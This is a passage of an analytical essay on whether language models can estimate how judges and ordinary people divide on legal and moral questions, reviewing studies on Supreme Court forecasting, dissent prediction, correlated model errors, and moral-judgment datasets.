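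The system's false positives were somewhat concentrated on disputed pairs, but less than the paper's emphasis suggests. Two-thirds of them (45 of 66) fell on the disputed third of the data. However, the third expert settled 93% of the disputes as "no", so disputed pairs made up 314 of the 565 pairs on which a false positive was possible. An even spread would have put about 37 false positives on disputed pairs.

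Even a "mistake" on a disputed pair matches a trained lawyer's answer, because one annotator answered "yes" and the other "no". A false positive on such a pair means that the system answered "yes", as one annotator did, and the third expert decided on "no". Treating the third expert's answer as the only correct one also partly explains the higher calibration error, for the reason Baan and colleagues gave when they objected to scoring confidence against a single label. Some of the disagreement reflected only a difference in strictness, since one annotator said "yes" to 67% of the pairs and the other to 50%.

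None of this explains why the models' confidence stayed steady on contested items. A system that recognised those items as contested should have given probabilities closer to 50%, whichever side it favoured. But these were classifiers built on fairly small models, and chatbots that reason at length might do better.

### How widely the answers spread

Many legal standards depend on what is "reasonable", and people disagree about that. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) put 25 such questions to 26 models, 20 times each, and surveyed 500 people. About half of the people said what amount of something they thought was reasonable, such as the length of a traffic stop, and the others said what amount they thought was ideal. The comparison below uses the first group.

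The models' answers differed significantly in spread from people's answers on 20 of the 25 questions. A typical answer's distance from the median, reported for 22 questions, was smaller for the models than for people on 13, the same on four, and larger on five.

| Question | People's median | Models' median | Typical distance from median, people | Typical distance from median, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
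| Length of a traffic stop (minutes) | 12 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Share of profits a car maker spends on extra safety features (%) | 15 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Chance that a company liable for pollution will pollute again (%) | 50 | 30 | 25 | 10 |
| Wait for a criminal trial (weeks) | 6 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal (days) | 10 | 90 | 8 | 60 |

A narrow spread of answers can be reasonable when the law already sets a figure. Nearly every model answer on how much notice a landlord should give before entering was 24 hours, which is the statutory figure in some US states. Federal law likewise gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order. The models may have been reproducing rules that most survey respondents didn't know, and a panel of judges might also have been nearly unanimous on those questions. But the models' answers were also tightly bunched on a car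 maker's safety budget, which no statute sets.

A wide spread can be just as misleading. On the immigration question, the models' answers varied far more than people's, but their median was nine times as high. Adding more models would not bring those answers closer to those of the people surveyed. Patel and colleagues also found that the models tended to favour the government and companies, and that their answers were slightly closer to those of older, white, male and more educated respondents. Using the models to estimate disagreement therefore risks missing some groups' views more than others'.

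### Models and judges on the same case

Few studies compare models with judges who decided the same case. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares the sentences that GPT, Gemini and Claude chose in two fictional cases involving rape and violence with those chosen by 123 retired judges. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The paper therefore suggests that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

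That inference fails if the right sentence is contested. Suppose half the judges would impose four years and the other half eight. The average is six years, which none of them would choose. A model that always answers "six years" is closer to the average than any judge, so it gets a perfect score on this test even though its answer doesn't show that the judges are divided.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o the war crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had used with federal judges. Unlike the judges, but much like law students in the same experiment, GPT-4o followed precedent and took no account of how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make it behave more like the judges, but none worked.

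A second experiment concerned choice of law, the rules that decide which jurisdiction's law applies to a dispute. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on an April 2026 lecture by Posner, says that human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made errors, while the models applied the rules the same way every time and made no mistakes. Under a flexible standard, though, a judge who departs from the usual result may be using discretion that the law allows rather than making a mistake.

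Consistency is good in someone who has to decide cases, but if a model gives the same verdict every time, even when half of a bench would reach the other result, its verdicts can't be used to gauge disagreement. The war crimes case also shows that a model has good reason to ignore sympathy for the defendant when it states what the law requires, but has to consider it when estimating how real judges would vote.

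Posner ended the lecture by saying of close cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." A court that followed this advice but left routine cases to a model would first have to know which cases were close.

### What agreement between models is worth

Combining answers from several companies' models wouldn't reliably reproduce a panel's disagreement either. Every real panel in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's set of cases had split, but one answer from each of their three models would have been unanimous about 60% of the time. This is a rough estimate based on how often each pair of models agreed, which ranged from 70% to 79% of answers. When three answers to a two-way question aren't unanimous, exactly two of the three pairs disagree, so the models would have split in half the sum of the three disagreement rates, or about 40% of cases.

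A new panel of judges would sometimes have been unanimous on these cases too. If two-thirds of the judges in the pool would rule the same way, three drawn at random would all agree a third of the time. The models' answers still look more uniform than that, but that uniformity had little to do with the courts' rulings, which the answers matched between 46% and 54% of the time. The paper treats these figures as significantly different from chance only because it counts all 20 answers to a question as separate evidence. With 500 questions, the margin of error is about four points either way, so none of the three models did clearly better or worse than chance.

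The shared summaries may explain some of the agreement, since a summary that leaned slightly to one side would have pushed every model the same way. Shared habits are the other likely cause. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured these outside law, on the task of choosing the better of two chatbot replies. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, and each was right 91–93% of the time. But the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ, the paper estimates the equivalent number of independent judges as

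n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4.

Choosing models from different companies didn't help much. On the same task, the average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

Such a correlation could make unanimity among models much weaker evidence that a legal answer is right. Suppose three models are each right 70% of the time on questions that have a right answer. If their answers are independent, a unanimous answer is right 93% of the time, as with three judges. If all three instead share one answer in 56% of cases and answer independently in the rest, which gives a correlation of 0.56, a unanimous answer is right only 75% of the time, barely better than one model alone. It is not known whether models share errors this strongly on legal questions, but their high agreement on the 2–1 cases makes it plausible.

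Disagreement between models isn't a reliable sign of a contested question either, since models can evidently agree on cases that divided judges and disagree more than people do about everyday words. In Choi's study, as Scher reports it, eight models showed almost no agreement on questions about ordinary meaning, scoring 0.05, while 1,007 people answering the same questions scored 0.29.

### The comparison still to be made

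A direct test would pair each split decision with a unanimous one from the same court, year and field of law, and would use only cases decided after the model's training data ends. The date matters because models memorise a lot of case law. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Gemini 3.8 Flash picked out a case's holding 74% of the time when given only its citation, compared with 20% for guessing. A model could therefore identify a question as hard by recalling a well-known dissent rather than by analysing the facts. Changing the names helps, but unusual facts can still make a case recognisable.

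Split decisions come with a dissent, which unanimous decisions lack, that gives a judge's best argument for the losing side. If researchers wrote the case summaries from the opinions, a model might tell the two groups apart by the quality of the losing arguments. Summaries written from the briefs that the parties filed before the ruling would be better.

For each case, the model should separately estimate who will win, what share of judges would vote each way, and how reliable that estimate is. Researchers could also repeat and reword the questions to test whether the model's answers are less stable on split cases. A simple score is the share of pairs in which the model predicts a more even vote for the split case than for the other case. Guessing would score 50%. Distinguishing a true rate of 60% from guessing with reasonable certainty would take about 200 pairs.

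Blair-Stanek and Van Durme count about 13,000 suitable 2–1 appeals since 1950, or roughly 175 a year. Collecting 200 new ones would therefore take researchers more than a year, and by then companies would have replaced the model they meant to test. It would be quicker to record several models' answers on pending appeals and wait for the rulings. At a dissent rate of 8%, researchers would need about 2,500 appeals to get 200 split decisions. Even a perfect model would score below 100%, because some of the unanimous panels will have included a judge who disagreed but didn't say so.

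## Can a model forecast a divided court and reason as a dissenter would?

People have been forecasting US Supreme Court decisions for decades, most of them to find out who will win. In 2009 the law professor Josh Blackman launched FantasySCOTUS, a league for predicting the Court's decisions. Its best players got up to 85% of cases right, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026). Blackman later helped build a program to make the same predictions using a random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) used the program to predict each term from earlier ones. It got about 72% of votes and 70% of outcomes right from 1816 to 2015.

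Those figures are less impressive than they seem, because the modern Court overturns most of the rulings it agrees to review. In the 2024–25 term, predicting a reversal every time would have been right in 73% of cases. When Stiglitz reran the random forest on that term, using only information available at oral argument, it was also right in 73%.

### One model for nine justices

Stiglitz then tried a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, on the same term. The training data covered the terms from 2010–11 to 2023–24 and included the lower court's decision, the briefs and the oral argument transcript in each case, but no press coverage or commentary. Other language models first condensed these documents into features, such as what was legally at stake and which side each justice questioned more sharply. The trained model estimated each justice's probability of voting to reverse, and simulations combined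 the nine probabilities into a forecast of the outcome.

| Forecaster, 2024–25 term | Votes correct | Outcomes correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| The same model trained without oral argument | 70% | 71% |
| Random forest | 68% | 73% |
| Always predicting reversal | 65% | 73% |
| FantasySCOTUS players | 81% | 76% |

The test covered only 56 cases, so the margin of error on the 82% is about ten points either way. In 54 of those cases, the model predicted two more outcomes correctly than the FantasySCOTUS players did. The players were better at predicting individual votes, though they could read commentary and change their forecasts until the ruling came out.

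Much of the model's success came from the justices' questions. Without them, it predicted outcomes no better than someone who always guessed reversal. Accuracy for Justices Sotomayor, Jackson and Gorsuch fell by ten points or more, while for Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett it hardly changed. A person who asks a chatbot about a legal problem has no transcript of nine justices discussing it, so the 82% figure is little evidence of how well a model would forecast from the facts and law alone.

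The model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated. On votes, they differed from the actual frequencies by about six percentage points on average, and the Brier score was 0.17. Stiglitz compares this with 0.35 for a forecaster who always predicts reversal with certainty. A stronger baseline, which gives every vote the average chance of reversal (about 65%), would score 0.23. It would also be almost perfectly calibrated, even though it uses no information about individual cases.

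### Predictable but contested

Stiglitz's results by vote count, leaving out a single 6–2 case, don't support the idea that the cases that divide judges are also the ones that are hard to forecast. They therefore give no reason to treat a model's uncertainty about the outcome as a warning that the question is contested.

| Vote | Cases | Votes correct, model | Outcomes correct, model | Outcomes correct, FantasySCOTUS |
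|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 23 | 75% | 87% | 87% |
| 8–1 | 3 | 75% | 100% | 67% |
| 7–2 | 10 | 66% | 60% | 50% |
| 6–3 | 9 | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| 5–4 | 8 | 68% | 75% | 75% |

The model predicted votes best in the 6–3 cases, but there were only nine of them, so the difference could be due to chance. The reported 87% accuracy in predicting the outcomes of the 23 unanimous cases may be too high. That figure would mean three errors, but Stiglitz lists five unanimous rulings that the model got wrong.

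The model also got about 52 of the 207 votes in unanimous cases wrong. Missing all nine votes in each of the five listed cases would account for only 45 of those errors, so in some cases where it picked the right winner, it must have predicted dissents that did not happen.

The Court tends to leave its most controversial rulings until June, yet the model got 90% of June outcomes right, compared with 67% in March, April and May. Stiglitz concludes that the June cases follow familiar lines, ideological and otherwise. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), for example, the Court ruled 6–3 for religious parents who wanted to withdraw their children from lessons using LGBT-themed storybooks. A forecaster could have guessed from the justices' records how they would vote, but the constitutional question would have been just as contested.

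Courts with similar forecasts can differ widely in how much their judges disagree. For example, this could be true of three nine-judge courts that each have an average chance of about 67% that a judge votes to reverse.

| How the judges vote | Chance of reversal | Chance of a divided court |
|---|---|---|
| Six are 99% likely to reverse and three are 99% likely to affirm | over 99% | nearly 100% |
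| Each independently has a 67% chance of voting to reverse | 86% | 97% |
| All nine vote together, with a 67% chance that they reverse | 67% | 0% |

The first court's ruling is the easiest to forecast even though its judges are certain to divide, while the third court's is the hardest even though its judges always agree. A model of the third court could give every vote a perfectly calibrated probability of 67%, but anyone who read 67% as a vote share would wrongly expect three dissents. To predict division, a model has to learn which judges vote together as well as how each one leans.

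This matters for Stiglitz's proposal to use the model to measure how well law guides people's conduct. The model got all eight outcomes right in civil rights cases but only six out of ten in criminal procedure, where Stiglitz suggests the law may have the open texture that Hart described. Stiglitz allows for other explanations, such as defendants pursuing weak claims because they face prison. The June result suggests another explanation, that a field may be predictable either because its rules are clear or because six justices reliably read an unclear rule one way and three the other. People can plan in both cases, but in the second their plans may fail when the Court's membership changes.

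### Too many party-line votes

General-purpose chatbots appear to rely too much on ideology when forecasting the Court's decisions. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 forecast every argued case of the 2025–26 term. All four models were released before the term began, so they can't have learned its rulings in training. They predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but much of their accuracy on individual justices reflected the Court's usual ideological alignment rather than analysis of the case. They also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow, technical grounds.

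Sarah Isgur, the editor of SCOTUSblog, found the same error in an informal test described in *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court*. She gave a popular AI model the briefs from the 2024–25 term. It predicted that 21% of cases would be unanimous and 42% would split 6–3, but 42% were unanimous and 15% split 6–3. Isgur blames the media coverage that models learn from. By one count, the use of words such as "liberal" and "Republican" in media reports on the Court tripled between 1980 and 2023. Her explanation is plausible, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of coverage.

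This mistake barely lowers ordinary accuracy scores. If a model forecasts 6–3 and the Court rules 9–0 for the side with six, the model still gets the winner and six of the nine votes right. Legalytics, a newsletter of court statistics, separates predicting votes from predicting winners because a forecaster can get eight votes right in a 5–4 case and still name the wrong side.

The models erred by treating questions as contested when the justices agreed on them, which is the opposite of overconfidence. Someone who relied on these models might conclude that a technical point about a filing deadline was political, and that the outcome depended on who appointed the judges. Temperature scaling wouldn't fix this, because it lowers a model's confidence in every case.

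A single model can also make both errors. It might predict a party-line split whenever a case mentions guns or immigration, and miss a real disagreement about unpaid estate tax, as GPT-4 Turbo did in Scher's study.

Some of the extra splits a model predicts may be partly right. Justices who disagree about a political question sometimes agree that the person suing had no right to bring the case. If a model predicted 6–3 on the political question and the Court instead ruled 9–0 that the person had no right to sue, the model was wrong about the ruling but possibly right about how the justices would have divided on the political question. To tell such predictions from plain errors, researchers would have to ask the model about each question separately.

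### Fourteen questions about a judge's philosophy

A judge's politics don't always show how the judge will reason. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Court held that a ban on false statements to a banking regulator does not cover statements that are misleading but not false. Stiglitz's model predicted that Justices Alito and Thomas would uphold the conviction, probably because they often vote against criminal defendants. They voted to overturn it, and Stiglitz suspects that their commitment to a statute's exact words outweighed their usual leaning.

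*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* uses LePhilBench, a benchmark from October 2026, to test whether models can work with commitments like these. The researchers collected 489 Supreme Court cases from December 2005 to June 2025, each with exactly one majority opinion and one dissent. They used 110 of the cases for testing, chosen so that each of eleven justices had written five of the majority opinions and five of the dissents.

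A law professor helped design fourteen questions about the philosophy behind an opinion, including whether the opinion follows a law's text or its purpose, whether it treats the Constitution's meaning as fixed or evolving, and whether it treats rights as nearly absolute or balances them against public interests. Three annotators with legal training answered every question for all 220 opinions, with "Unknown/Hard to Say" as an option. The researchers kept all 9,240 answers instead of merging each set of three into one.

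Pairs of annotators gave the same answer 69% of the time. They agreed more than three-quarters of the time on questions about text and purpose, but only 53% of the time on whether an opinion was conservative or liberal in the American sense. So even trained readers often disagree about an opinion's politics, which chatbots seem to assume readily.

Ten current models then answered the same questions, and the best agreed with the annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. Every model chose "hard to say" more often when the annotators split two to one than when they were unanimous, and most often when all three gave different answers. This is some of the best evidence that current models express more uncertainty where trained people disagree.

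This evidence is limited because when three answers to a three-option question all differ, one is always "hard to say". The models may have detected only that the opinion offered little evidence either way. They were also describing opinions that judges had already written. When asked to predict a justice's answer to the legal question itself, they could answer only yes or no.

### Predicting the dissenter's answer

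For those predictions, the model received a summary of the facts, the legal question and a profile of one justice. The profile was fourteen numbers between −1 and 1, averaged from the same model's scores of the philosophy in the justice's earlier opinions. The researchers withheld the justice's name and whether he or she had dissented. They asked about each case twice, once with the profile of the majority opinion's author and once with the dissenter's. The two correct answers are opposite, so a model that ignores the profile gets exactly 50% right.

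| Model | Gives the Court's answer when there is no profile | Correct on the majority's author, with profile | Correct on the dissenter, with profile | Correct overall, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 95% | 89% | 53% | 71% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 93% | 80% | 57% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 82% | 49% | 65% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 95% | 88% | 36% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 92% | 83% | 20% | 52% |
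| Average of all ten models | 91% | 83% | 41% | 62% |

On average, a profile raised accuracy on dissents by 31 points and lowered it on majority opinions by 8. If the profiles had only made the models switch answers at random, the gain and the loss would have been equal, and overall accuracy would have stayed at 50%. The profiles must therefore have given the models some information about how the justices would vote.

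But 41% is still worse than tossing a coin, and most models usually gave the Court's answer even with a description of the dissenter's philosophy. To represent a disagreement, a model has to get both sides of the same case right. The averages imply that the models did this in somewhere between 23% and 41% of cases. The upper limit is how often they were right about the dissenter. The lower limit assumes that those cases include all of the 17% in which they were wrong about the majority's author. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model, the range is 42% to 53%.

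To check how much the gain depended on politics, the researchers also removed the conservative-or-liberal score from a version of the profile that gives recent opinions more weight. The overall gain fell only from 11.9 points to 10.1, so most of it evidently didn't depend on that score. The models might still have inferred a justice's politics from the other scores, since Supreme Court justices who favour a fixed constitutional meaning are mostly conservative.

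### Writing in a judge's voice

A yes-or-no answer can't show whether a model could give the dissenter's reasons. In *JudgeMeNot*, Razumenko, Sturm and Grinberg (2026) worked on the reasons directly by tuning models to write in Hebrew as individual judges do. They first trained a model to predict the next word in a judge's decisions, then trained it on instructions and responses they had generated from those decisions. This combination came closer to the judges' vocabulary, style and meaning than the other methods they tried, and the paper reports that the generated text is indistinguishable from human judges' reasoning.

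That is impressive, especially in a language with much less training text than English. But a model could imitate a dissenter's writing convincingly while arguing for a result the dissenter would have rejected.

*Facts & Fictions* (Princeton CITP, 2026) describes a test for a related use, helping lawyers practise for oral argument. A model predicts what a particular Supreme Court justice will say next, and 20 measures assess how realistic and useful the question is. A realistic question can be good practice even if it gives no clue to the justice's vote. An exercise in the National Law Review came closer to combining votes and reasons. Three AI tools read the record of one case, predicted every justice's vote, and drafted a majority opinion and a separate one. The article presents this as a demonstration, and one case is too few to measure how well the tools perform.

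### Memory or reasoning?

The models tested on LePhilBench were released in 2026, after the Court had decided every case in the test. When given no profile, only a short summary of the facts and the question, they gave the Court's answer 91% of the time. Always choosing the more common answer would have matched the Court in 57% of cases. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* attributes most of the models' accuracy to their recalling the cases.

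A comparison with unseen cases supports that explanation. In the 31 divided cases of the 2024–25 term, Stiglitz's model got 77% of outcomes right, with the help of briefs and oral argument. If the LePhilBench models could do as well by analysis alone, they would still have to remember about 60% of the outcomes to reach 91%:

0.60 + 0.40 × 0.77 ≈ 0.91.

This is only a rough estimate, because the models and cases differ, and a summary of the facts may hint at the result. The prompt told the models not to use information from the actual ruling, but such an instruction is not a reliable control.

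Testing a model on cases decided after its training works better. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, before the first argument of the term on which Stiglitz tested it. But Stiglitz used other "frontier" language models to condense the documents, and if any of them had been trained on the rulings, information about the outcomes could have leaked into the features. Stiglitz's public forecasts for the 2025–26 term avoid this problem for cases that were still pending when the forecasts appeared.

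It also helps to put all of a term's cases in either the training set or the test set. Some earlier researchers split cases from the same years at random between the two. A model can then learn from one ruling that the Court was, say, unusually hostile to federal agencies that year, and use this to predict another. This tends to make test scores too high.

Asking about both justices in a case, as LePhilBench does, cancels out any memory of who won but not memory of who dissented. A profile's fourteen scores may be enough to identify Justice Thomas, for instance, and a model that recognises the profile could then recall his vote. The researchers accept that this is possible and suggest tests with unfamiliar cases and altered profiles. A researcher could, for example, change a profile from favouring a law's text to favouring its purpose and see whether the predicted answer changes. This would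 be convincing only in a new case, because in an old one the altered profile might match another justice whose vote the model has also memorised.

The most reliable test would therefore be to give a model several justices' profiles while a case is pending and publish its predicted votes and reasons before the ruling. The Court has decided about 25 cases a year with exactly one majority opinion and one dissent, so a test as large as LePhilBench's would take more than four years.

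## Can court votes teach a model about moral disagreement?

People also ask chatbots moral questions, such as whether a family should stop feeding a relative who will never regain consciousness. Judges have split over such cases. A model trained on their votes might learn how people disagree about the moral question, but only if the judges disagreed about morality and not just about what the law required.

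### What judges have to offer

Many split decisions have an obvious moral side. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the US Supreme Court voted 5–4 to ban the death penalty for crimes committed before the age of 18. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it voted 5–4 that police generally need a warrant for records of where someone's phone has been. In *Lambert and Others v. France* (2015), the Grand Chamber in Strasbourg voted 12–5 that France could let doctors stop feeding a man in a vegetative state.

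The judges in these cases heard both sides and knew that someone's life or liberty depended on the result. Several large datasets of moral judgments come from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a dispute they were in and strangers say who was in the wrong. The commenters usually hear only one side and face no consequences for a careless verdict.

Judges also have to explain their votes, which matters because people can reach the same verdict for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon and Centa Strahovnik (2026) collected verdicts and reasons from people and models on 500 moral questions. The models often gave the majority's verdict, but their reasons put more or less weight than people's did on considerations such as harm, respect and promise-keeping. A model could therefore predict votes well and still misdescribe what people disagree about. Majority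 opinions and dissents supply at least some of the reasons that votes leave out.

### One case, three kinds of disagreement

Nancy Cruzan was 25 when a car crash in Missouri left her in a persistent vegetative state. Her parents asked the hospital to stop feeding her through a tube, but Missouri's highest court required clear and convincing evidence that she would have wanted this, and held that her remarks to a housemate were not enough. In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990), the US Supreme Court upheld that requirement by five votes to four. The justices disagreed about at least four things.

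| Point in dispute | Majority side | Dissenters | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which mistake is worse? | Wrongly stopping, because nobody can undo a death | Wrongly continuing is also irreversible, since it prolongs an existence she would have refused | Moral |
| May a state value a life apart from what the patient would want? | Yes | No, according to Justice Brennan | Moral, with legal consequences |
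| How strong is the constitutional right to refuse feeding? | They assumed that a competent patient has it, but allowed Missouri to demand strong proof of an incompetent patient's wishes | Strong enough to defeat Missouri's rule | Legal authority |
| Who should set the rules? | Mainly the states | Federal judges must step in when a state's rule overrides the patient's interests | Institutional role |

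Justice Scalia voted with the majority but wrote separately that federal courts had no business in this field. He argued that the Constitution doesn't define when a life becomes worthless, and that the justices know this no better than "nine people picked at random from the Kansas City telephone directory". His vote was largely about who should decide, so it is weak evidence of what he thought the family should do.

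The soft label for this case, 5/9 or 0.56, measures support for Missouri's rule of evidence. Relabelling it as "56% of judges think it is wrong to stop feeding her" would be a mistake, because all nine justices could have thought that stopping was kinder and still have split 5–4 on the rule. Friends later gave new evidence of her wishes, a Missouri judge allowed the tube to be removed, and she died in December 1990.

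To learn about the moral dispute, a model would need labels on the separate points. Someone would have to read the opinions to assign those labels, and others could dispute them. On Dworkin's view of law, for instance, the second row can't be split into a moral part and a legal part, because judges need moral principles to work out what the Constitution means.

### Where law and morality come apart

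In *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), the Supreme Court voted seven to two to strike down Connecticut's ban on the use of contraceptives, which applied even to married couples. Justices Stewart and Black dissented because they thought nothing in the Constitution forbade the ban. Yet Stewart called the law "uncommonly silly", and Black found it as offensive as his colleagues did. A soft label of 0.78 (seven votes out of nine) correctly describes the legal disagreement, but would badly mislead anyone who read it as the share of justices who disliked the ban.

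Precedent can also hide moral disagreement. Since *Roper*, a lower-court judge who believes that some 17-year-old murderers deserve to die has had to rule against executing them. Three such judges would vote 3–0, and a model trained on that vote would learn that the question is settled. It is settled in the law these judges must apply, but people still disagree about whether such executions are morally wrong.

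Most moral questions never reach a court, because nobody has a legal claim to bring. No judge will rule on whether someone should have told a dying friend the truth. Courts hear many cases involving punishment, privacy and family breakdown, but very few involving the ordinary unkindness that people ask chatbots about.

Judges are also a narrow group. The nine who decided *Cruzan* were eight men and one woman, all lawyers, with an average age of 69. The Strasbourg court's judges come from dozens of countries, which helps, but they too are senior lawyers. Their legal training is the reason to consult them on a point of procedure. It is much less clear that this training makes them better at judging when a life is worth prolonging, and Scalia evidently thought it did not.

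### Asking ordinary people instead

The largest alternative datasets are less selective about whom they include. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020), in *Scruples*, collected verdicts on more than 32,000 stories from the Reddit forum. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected both verdicts and commenters' reasons from a smaller set of newer posts. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, chose only 135 dilemmas, but each has at least 50 verdicts.

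| Source of judgments | Questions | Judgments per question |
|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg votes (SV-ECHR) | 17,604 | usually 7 |
| Lourie and colleagues | 32,766 | 19 on average, median 8 |
| Russo and colleagues | 1,618 | 32 on average |
| Chen and colleagues | 135 | 406 on average |

A typical story in the *Scruples* collection has hardly more votes than a Chamber case, so Reddit doesn't always have the advantage in number of votes. The bigger difference is in how often people disagree. Only about 7% of the Strasbourg votes were split, whereas Russo and colleagues' dilemmas are spread evenly from near-unanimity to an almost equal split. A model trained on those dilemmas would see far more disagreement.

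Reddit users are not a sample of the public, however. They choose which posts to answer, and they can read earlier comments before writing their own. Reading those comments probably affects their verdicts. Chen and colleagues had 2,159 people judge dilemmas twice. Among those who saw how Reddit users had divided between the two rounds, 15.9% changed their verdict or became less confident, compared with 5.3% of those who saw nothing about other people's views. So neither a Reddit thread nor a panel of judges gives a count of independent opinions.

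Lourie and colleagues also found a way to separate a model's uncertainty from disagreement among people, which a single percentage mixes together. They changed the model's last step to output a positive number for each possible verdict. With two verdicts, (1, 1) and (50, 50) both mean an expected share of 50%, but (1, 1) implies a 22% chance that eight commenters will be unanimous, and (50, 50) only a 1% chance. Training on the full vote counts teaches the model which pair of numbers fits. The same method would work on court votes such as 5–2.

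### Do models match the spread of moral judgments?

Russo and colleagues tested ten language models from 2024 and early 2025. They had one of the ten, GPT-4o-mini, retell each Reddit post, and kept only the 7% of retellings that it could no longer identify as coming from the forum. Each model then judged each dilemma as many times as people had. For each dilemma, the researchers compared how often people and the model judged the behaviour acceptable.

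The models came close when people nearly all agreed. When people were almost evenly divided, OpenAI's models were off by about 34 percentage points, and a mixture of all the models by about 30. The models often gave nearly the same verdict every time, usually "acceptable". Averaged over all the dilemmas, OpenAI's models were off by 23 to 25 points. A program that answered "50%" to everything would have been off by about 25, because the dilemmas were spread so evenly. It would have done very well on the contested dilemmas, where the models did poorly, and badly on the clear ones, where they did well.

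The models' reasons also covered a narrower range of values. The ten most common values in the models' reasons made up 82% of all mentions of values, compared with 35% for the ten most common in people's reasons. Autonomy accounted for 22% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

Russo and colleagues then told the models to reason from particular values, drawn at random in proportion to how often people had raised them on that topic. The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the most contested dilemmas. The 5-point gap looks too good, because with about 32 human and 32 model verdicts per dilemma, chance alone should put even a perfect model about ten points off when people are evenly divided. The values also came from reasons in the same dataset, so the method needs a test on new dilemmas.

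Newer models may have become more one-sided on hard moral questions. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models 302 difficult dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. Nineteen models leaned towards keeping the rule, and newer releases from most developers leaned further that way. An earlier study of the same kind of dilemma found that models were much closer to an even split.

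For 20 of the dilemmas, they also surveyed 132 people and sorted the answers into three groups: mostly for breaking the rule, mostly for keeping it, and roughly even. The best-matching models from six developers fell into the same group as people on 35% to 65% of the dilemmas, compared with about 33% for guessing. The comparison is rough because each person saw only one of up to four versions of a dilemma. If the versions were split evenly, each got about 33 answers, which gives a margin of error of up to 17 points either way.

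The versions differed in ways known to sway people. Replacing strangers with the person's own family made people 12 points more willing to break the rule, while spelling out the greater good made them only 8 points more willing. Most models' answers shifted most when the greater good was spelled out. So a model can match how people divide over one dilemma and still fail to predict how they would divide if the facts changed slightly. A user whose problem differs slightly from the original dilemma needs that second prediction.

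Models also understate disagreement between countries. *World Values Survey* and Pew data show wide differences over sex before marriage and homosexuality, and *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) found that models' answers varied too little, especially on topics like these.

### When the rule seems unjust

A judge who dislikes the result a rule requires may follow the rule anyway or look for a way around it. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared how models and people handle this conflict, using six experiments with about 50,000 decisions in total. They gave short invented cases to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, laypeople and legal professionals, including some judges.

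People balanced the legal rules against justice, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the rules when told to do justice. Asking for reasons or showing precedents had little effect on the models, though it did affect people. The models became somewhat less rigid when the researchers told them to consider how sympathetic a party was or to predict what a judge would do, but they remained far more rigid than people. Their decisions also varied much less than people's. Posner and Saran's war crimes experiment had provided similar evidence from one model and one case.

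The pattern extends to contracts. *AI and the Law* describes an experiment in which people sometimes gave up their contractual rights, or even shared a loss, when the other party was in real hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared the loss, and treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally right.

A model that can switch cleanly between what the law requires and what would be fair has some appeal for a user who wants separate answers. But it is a poor substitute for a bench of judges, whose votes reflect both. The same finding limits what votes can teach. If legal professionals let justice influence how they read a rule, a 5–2 vote reflects both their moral and legal views, and nobody can tell from the count how much each contributed.

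### Three aims and what courts can supply

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to make models reflect people's differing values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims. A model can present the whole range of reasonable answers, adopt a view the user requests, or give each answer as often as a chosen population does. The paper calls the first aim Overton pluralism, after the political term for the range of ideas the public will accept.

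| Aim | Applied to *Cruzan* | Most useful court record | What that record leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the range of reasonable views | Set out the positions on stopping the feeding | Majority opinions, concurrences and dissents | Positions that no judge wrote down |
| Adopt a requested view | Answer as Justice Brennan would | A judge's profile and earlier opinions | Moral views that the judge set aside to follow the law |
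| Match a population's distribution | Reproduce how judges would divide | Vote shares | Everyone who isn't a judge |

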